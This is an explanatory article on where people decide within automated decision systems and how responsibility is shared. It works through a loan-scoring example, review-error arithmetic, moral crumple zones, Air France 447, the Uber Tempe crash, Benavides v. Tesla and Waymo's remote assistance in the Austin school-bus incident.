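# Human decision points in AI systems: how operators' choices shape outcomes and who is responsible

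## Where people decide in an automated system, and what responsibility requires

An automated decision system is software, sometimes built into a machine, that scores, sorts, recommends or acts in matters that people used to settle by themselves. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, police forces to assess reports of violence, hospitals to analyse scans, and carmakers to control steering and braking. In nearly all of them, people still set up the system, give it tasks, respond to its prompts, monitor it, approve its output or handle complaints afterwards. A *decision point* is a moment when a person's choice can change what the system does or what follows from its output, and the *operator* is the person who makes that choice.

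Besides the operator, two organisations are usually involved. The *developer* builds the system. The *deployer* puts it to use and sets operators' working conditions, including their hours, screens, targets and power to say no. The *decision chain* is the whole sequence from design and configuration, through the system's output and the operator's choice, to the effect on a person. Investigators, courts and researchers have traced such chains in crashes, police work, insurance, courtrooms, software engineering and laboratory experiments, and they do not always agree on which step mattered most.

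### The decision points in order

A loan application can illustrate all the points where people make decisions in an automated system. Suppose a bank buys a scoring system that estimates how likely each applicant is to leave the loan unpaid. A hospital nurse on rolling one-year contracts applies for €12,000.

The first decision point comes months before the nurse applies. A risk manager at the bank configures the system and permits it to approve a loan by itself if the estimated risk is below 5% and to refuse one by itself if the risk is above 30%. Everything in between goes to a loan officer. The head of lending then instructs the system to calculate each applicant's income from the last twelve months of bank statements. The nurse took four months of unpaid leave last year, so this seemingly harmless instruction will make her usual income look lower than it is.

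When the nurse's application arrives, the system cannot classify her contract, so a clerk has to choose between "permanent" and "temporary", the only options on the form. The clerk picks "temporary", which raises her estimated risk from 18% to 27%. Meanwhile, a supervisor monitors daily totals and could suspend the system if refusals jumped, but a single refusal would barely change the totals. The loan officer then receives her file with a recommendation to refuse. The officer can approve the recommendation or make an *override*, which is a decision to depart from what the system recommends or is doing. If the officer refuses the loan, the nurse can appeal, and a second employee reviews the case with her payslips at hand.

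Researchers call one of the two middle arrangements in this sequence a *human in the loop*: the output takes effect only after a person acts on it, as with the nurse's file. They call the other a *human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with the automatic refusals above 30%. One bank can use both at once. If the clerk's answer had moved the nurse's score to 31%, the system would have refused her application without a loan officer opening her file.

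Both arrangements become awkward when a system takes many small steps in a row. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an AI agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She gains little by delegating if she approves every reply, but occasional reviews of overall patterns are too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They therefore rely heavily on choices she makes before the agent starts: its rules, its limits, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her.

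They build on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. The more a process runs by itself, the harder it is to monitor, and the more of the supervision happens in planning and teaching beforehand and in learning afterwards. At the bank, the risk manager and the head of lending therefore matter at least as much to the nurse as the officer who signs her refusal.

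An appeal can correct one refusal, but someone at the bank who counts the appeals may also notice that the contract question misleads clerks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which staff follow many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. It adds a third layer, compliance oversight, for enforcing regulations and contracts.

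### Four meanings of "responsible"

If the nurse should have got the loan, who is responsible for the refusal depends on which meaning of "responsible" is intended.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. The clerk, the officer, the risk manager, and the developer's employee who wrote a question with two options all have it. *Role responsibility* is the duty that comes with a job, and it exists before anything goes wrong. For example, the supervisor has to watch the totals even if they never change. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. *Legal responsibility* means that a court or regulator may punish someone or order them to pay. It can fall on the bank as a company even if no employee deserves blame.

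These often occur separately. The clerk helped to cause the refusal but answered a badly built question honestly. The supervisor may have neglected the screen all week, a clear failure in the role, without affecting the nurse. Baum and colleagues propose a further position between duty and blame, called strict moral answerability. On this view, the person who set an agent's terms has to answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

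### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known enough about the situation or been able to find out.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use a finer version of the same idea to ask when a human overseer is effective. They divide control into causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference, and self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. They call knowledge "epistemic access". They argue that these three together are sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has all three and also has fitting intentions, meaning a desire to reduce the risk. A broken stop button gives no causal power, only what they call a pseudo-option. If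 they are right, there is much less reason to blame a loan officer for missing mistakes when her bank has taken away what she needs to catch them.

Working conditions can weaken both:

- **Time pressure.** The officer has three minutes per file. She cannot read the payslips, so she knows less. An override needs a written justification that takes ten minutes, so she also controls less than her job description suggests.
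- **Missing information.** Her screen shows "27%, refuse" and leaves out the answer about the contract. She does not know that there is anything to correct, and a power to override is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it.
- **Lack of authority.** A manager must countersign each override and seldom does. The officer can object but cannot change the result. Since the bank regards the decision as settled elsewhere, it has not given her access to the bank statements either.
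- **Work targets.** Her bonus depends on keeping overrides below 2%. She is still free to press the button, at a personal cost. The target also gives her a reason not to look for evidence that would oblige her to press it, and so bears on her intentions as well.

These conditions don't excuse every officer. An officer who had the payslips open and refused anyway is still to blame, as is one who had time to look but didn't bother. But whoever set the three minutes and the 2% had control over those conditions and could have foreseen their effect, so they bear part of the responsibility.

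Attention is harder to maintain, since even a conscientious person can lose it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The overseer then lacks what the paper calls self-control, despite having done nothing wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

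### Automation bias and the arithmetic of review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it omits, even when other evidence points the other way. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a loan officer might see "refuse" and skip the payslips, or a supervisor might assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded.

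*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on the first kind. It focused on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the model's two candidate answers raised participants' accuracy well above the baseline on the questions the model had got right, but brought no significant benefit on those it had got wrong. The participants were therefore of little extra help where the model needed correcting, although the result does not show that seeing the answers made them less accurate.

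People also make the opposite mistake of overriding accurate outputs. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which reviewers did this because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. Judging whether review is worthwhile requires counting both kinds of mistake, which takes only simple arithmetic.

Let the system err at rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, which is the *catch rate*, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. Without review, the share of wrong outcomes is *e*. With review it is

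*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*)

where the first term stands for the system's errors that the reviewer misses and the second for new errors that the reviewer makes. The total is smaller than *e* only if

*c* · *e* > *w*(1 − *e*).

If *e* = 5%, *c* = 40% and *w* = 3%, the system is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 refusals it recommends at the bank. The officer catches 20 of these errors and misses 30. She also overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 28.5 errors on average. Her review therefore raises the total from 50 to 58.5. She overturns a much larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones, but there are nineteen times as many right ones. A reviewer with the same *c* and *w* reduces errors only when the system is wrong in more than *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 7%, of cases.

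The bank may want to watch her *acceptance rate*, the share of outputs that she leaves unchanged. It would learn very little from it:

| Reviewer | Outputs accepted | System errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| *c* = 40%, *w* = 3% | 95.15% | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Perfect | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect reviewer of this system would accept 95% of its outputs, and the officer who makes matters worse accepts almost exactly the same share. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong, for instance by deciding a sample of files again from scratch or planting known errors.

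The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting a loan, the officer's review reduces total harm from 500 units to 328.5, even though it increases the number of errors.

She could also try to catch more wrong outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, a problem from psychology in which a person has to pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output, *c* is the hit rate and *w* is the false-alarm rate. If the bank tells an officer to be more suspicious, she will tend to raise both. She needs better evidence, such as the payslips, to raise *c* without raising *w*.

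*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, planted errors among the judge's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement had overturned an output, review would have reduced errors only for a system that was wrong in more than about 18% of cases. Disagreeing on a rating form is different from overriding an output, though, so these experts' real effect on outcomes could be better or worse than this estimate.

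The catch rate also changes when the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint on reviewing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, draws on earlier findings that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. So as *e* falls, *c* may fall too, and both changes would make the condition harder to meet. The preprint also warns that if AI-assisted development triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

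Adding a reviewer can therefore lead to more mistakes while giving the deployer someone to blame for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator of the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use human review to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

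Suppose the bank's system learns from new data and, over a year, starts giving lower scores to everyone on a rolling contract. The developer's engineers tested it properly and had no reason to expect this. The risk manager saw normal totals, and the officer saw scores without reasons. All of them contributed to the refusals, but perhaps none had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case where harm occurs but no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

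Some apparent gaps in responsibility disappear on inspection, because someone did skip a test or ignore a complaint. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a "problem of many hands", in which key individuals are responsible but hard to identify because so many people were involved.

Operators can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the operator absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure and protects the technological system. The term covers more than scapegoating, because the pattern can arise unintentionally from how a system divides up control and how the press reports accidents. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees the same danger in drone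 swarms for disaster response, where operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting the system or dissenting from it.

One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Under normal law, the flight computer overrides any pilot input that would cause a stall, but pilots don't have this protection under alternate law. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled his stick back, and soon a synthetic voice called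 out "stall". The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, but he mostly kept pulling back.

The cockpit made this mistake hard to discover. Neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. No instrument directly showed them the angle at which the wings met the air. Once that angle passed 40 degrees and the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water about four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

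Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time for a relatively simple recovery, and the stall warning had at one stage sounded for 54 seconds without a break. She objects to how much of the blame fell on them. The French investigators listed the crew's responses together with training and the feedback that the system gave, while American news outlets put the pilots in the headline. She also traces this imbalance to aviation rules. A United States regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and American certification counts an autopilot as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the problem lies in the handover itself, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. Because these rules are American and the airline was French, they support her general account of aviation better than her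 reading of this crash.

Moral crumple zones do not always form. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain.

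Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame and left legal liability aside. In 2023, a lower court in France acquitted Airbus and Air France over the Flight 447 crash, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused it. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, and the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, faulted the lower court for overlooking the causal chain within which the pilots had acted. Air France was accused of not training crews for icing of the sensors. Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines urgently about the faults, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus,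 Air France guilty* (2026).

Under this ruling, the pilots' actions still count among the causes of the crash, but legal responsibility falls on the organisations that shaped the conditions in which they flew. Analysts cited in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) thought the judgment was unlikely to change aviation regulators' view of the accident, and both companies said they would take the case to France's highest court.

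## Supervising a self-driving car and the Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who learned that their autopilot had disconnected, Vasquez got no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact.

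Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's sensor logs, film from a camera facing the driver, and streaming records that the police had obtained, so they could compare what the software was doing with where Vasquez was looking, almost moment by moment.

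### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object and used the classification to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object ("other") would stay where it was. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed.

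It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
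| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

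The car slowed slightly before the alert only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software could check the hazard again and the safety driver could take over, but no sound alerted her when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as those limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

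Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, but within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low thirties. The software had lost much more time by repeatedly reclassifying her.

Vasquez had put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive. Her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

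She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers logged events. The tablet's records showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the finding that it distracted her is based on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

The NTSB also worked out what an attentive driver could have done. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lanes. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead and just entering the next lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, but Vasquez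 looked up about one second before impact.

She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the television station KTNV. In the film from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to support this account, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the film suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later, but perhaps still in time to avoid her.

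### Uber's earlier choices

Several of Uber's decisions in the months before the crash had left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard.

The Volvo came with a factory system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber arranged for this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

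Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, more than two seconds earlier than Uber's alert. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided it or slowed down significantly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on when each system would have priority.

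Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train safety drivers for this, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Yet the software it tested on city streets didn't account for them, which left the safety driver to respond.

Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB regarded the second employee as another person who could spot hazards and as a reminder to the driver of her duties. A driver is also less likely to play a television show beside a colleague. Vasquez had begun her training in the passenger seat, and Uber switched her to the single-operator role less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies,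 such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

Supervisors could check on drivers by watching film from the inward-facing camera, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban this way between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It knew that some safety drivers used their phones, but had no good way of finding out how many. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed film of Vasquez before the crash. She had never been in trouble at work, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

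The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, so no state official had examined any of these choices.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that chimed and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

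### What an accident investigation counts as a cause

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its investigators are therefore free to list everyone who could have changed the outcome, including people whom no court would hold liable.

The method has three main steps. Investigators first establish the sequence of events from several independent records. Uber, a party to the investigation, supplied the software logs, but investigators compared its data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's own recorders and found them consistent. Investigators then rule out possible explanations. The NTSB excluded fatigue, poor training and mechanical faults. It also excluded drug use by Vasquez, but relied on a police expert's examination at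 the scene because nobody tested her blood.

Finally, they ask whether the crash would still have happened if one thing had been different. Either an attentive driver or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the collision or reduced the car's speed when it hit Herzberg. By this test, both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to disable the system helped cause the death, and the investigators had to decide how to rank them.

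The NTSB found that the *probable cause* was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed *contributing factors*, conditions that made the crash more likely or removed a chance of preventing it. Three concerned Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the weaker monitoring that sets in when a system seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two more factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

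The investigators put the failure closest to the impact first, but they also found that Uber's safety culture had helped to create the conditions for Vasquez's long distraction, so "probable cause" should not be read as "most to blame". All six of their recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials, and one to Uber.

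Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He criticised Vasquez for looking at her phone, but also accused Uber's managers of complacency because they had stopped putting a second employee in each car when testing seemed to be going well.

### The criminal case

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided whether to bring criminal charges, but it had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), explained that her office had agreed to make only the charging decision. She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Phoenix New Times quoted her. According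 to Fortune (2019), she also said that the police should investigate Vasquez further, and the case returned to Maricopa County.

Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her mind, because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a defined offence. The NTSB could criticise Uber's lack of a safety department without showing that it was a crime.

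Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal website). The charge carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the agreement, the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

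The NTSB found failures by Vasquez, Uber and the state, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Uber paid a settlement, which did not require a court to decide what the company had done wrong.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The argument that Vasquez took the blame for a failure she had little control over begins with her job, which was to monitor an automated system. The NTSB reviewed decades of research on people who do this kind of work, in settings from air traffic control to shipping, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Vasquez had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip gave her another reason to think the car could manage without her.

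Uber's rules made little allowance for this. They permitted up to ten hours of driving a day and required a break only after four and a half hours. After the crash, the company cut the limit to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, it had also removed the colleague and the factory warning that might have brought Vasquez's attention back to the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation.

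However, her duty was to watch the road throughout the drive, and someone who did that would have had at least about two seconds to respond. She had training, a clear view, and a working brake and steering wheel, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones. In terms of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, she had control over the car and could have learned of the danger by looking ahead. The pilots of Flight 447 faced a more confusing task because their stall warning was misleading.

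The timing also counts against her. The show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered a public road, and the crash came 39 minutes into the drive, so she had not lost concentration after hours of watching an empty road. Boredom on earlier trips may explain why the show seemed harmless, but she still decided to play it.

The NTSB nevertheless called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If that is right, Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would do something similar, and its own disciplinary cases were further evidence of the risk. A driver can still be blamed for a predictable lapse, but the employer also has a duty to guard against it. Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

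Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had too much control to count as a bystander, and she deserved some of the blame. The idea fits the legal outcome better, since she alone was criminally punished for a crash that several of Uber's decisions had made more likely. Her prosecution would have been a much clearer example if she had kept her phone in her bag and her eyes on the road, but had been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped out. Uber's software would have behaved the same way, and Herzberg might still have died.

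### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court in Florida has since divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

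On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). McGee bore the other 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, more than 80% of it in punitive damages.

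Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he had been distracted. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was, and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The NTSB had earlier listed Autopilot in its Tempe report among several carmakers' product names that can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself.

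McGee and Vasquez made similar mistakes, but their positions differed. Vasquez was a trained employee whose job was to supervise an experimental car. McGee was an ordinary driver whose expectations may have come partly from Tesla's marketing. If Tesla encouraged him to rely on the system too much, it influenced his choice to reach for the phone, much as Uber influenced Vasquez's choice by having her work alone and rarely checking on her.

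The kind of proceeding also mattered. A civil jury dividing fault can find a driver mostly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay. The Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether to charge each possible defendant, and because they chose not to charge Uber, it received no share of criminal responsibility. But the Florida percentages are one jury's judgement on one set of evidence, so they do not show what share of fault Uber would have received if Herzberg's family had gone to trial.

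Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Business groups, in a brief summarised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), oppose making carmakers liable for omitting features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages, so the limit would be about $128 million.

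The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, objects specifically to the punitive damages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is not convincing by itself, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company with a minority share of the responsibility for a crash can still have behaved very badly. The foundation also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a much stronger reason to cancel the award if the appeal judges accept it.

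In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A week later, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers supported them, arguing that liability encourages companies to build safer products and does not hold back innovation (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The appeal was still before the court in November 2026, when Tesla again asked the judges to throw out the verdict and blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

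## The remote assistant and the Austin school bus in 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the opposite direction and stopped. Unlike the car in Tempe, it had no safety driver. The car sent a question to a *remote assistant*, a person elsewhere who can advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

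This sequence comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published on 3 March. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it, a fourth passed in the Waymo's direction before the assistant replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo past the bus. No crash occurred. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing these signals.

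Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB's account gives no reason for the question.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the investigation opened in January that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may not appear before 2027.

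### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the person only supplies information or advice, and the car's software does the driving. Waymo described its remote assistance system in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. When the car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. After a few seconds, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for another car's request.

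Assistants therefore do not follow a car throughout its trip, and they may know nothing about the street before the question appears. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies, and that the software can reject an assistant's advice.

Companies differ in how much they let remote staff drive a car rather than advise it. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

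About 70 Waymo assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handles the more complex work, such as collisions and contact with the police. According to Waymo's letter, assistants train for each type of task, must have had a clean driving record for five years, and retrain every six months. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and learn American road rules.

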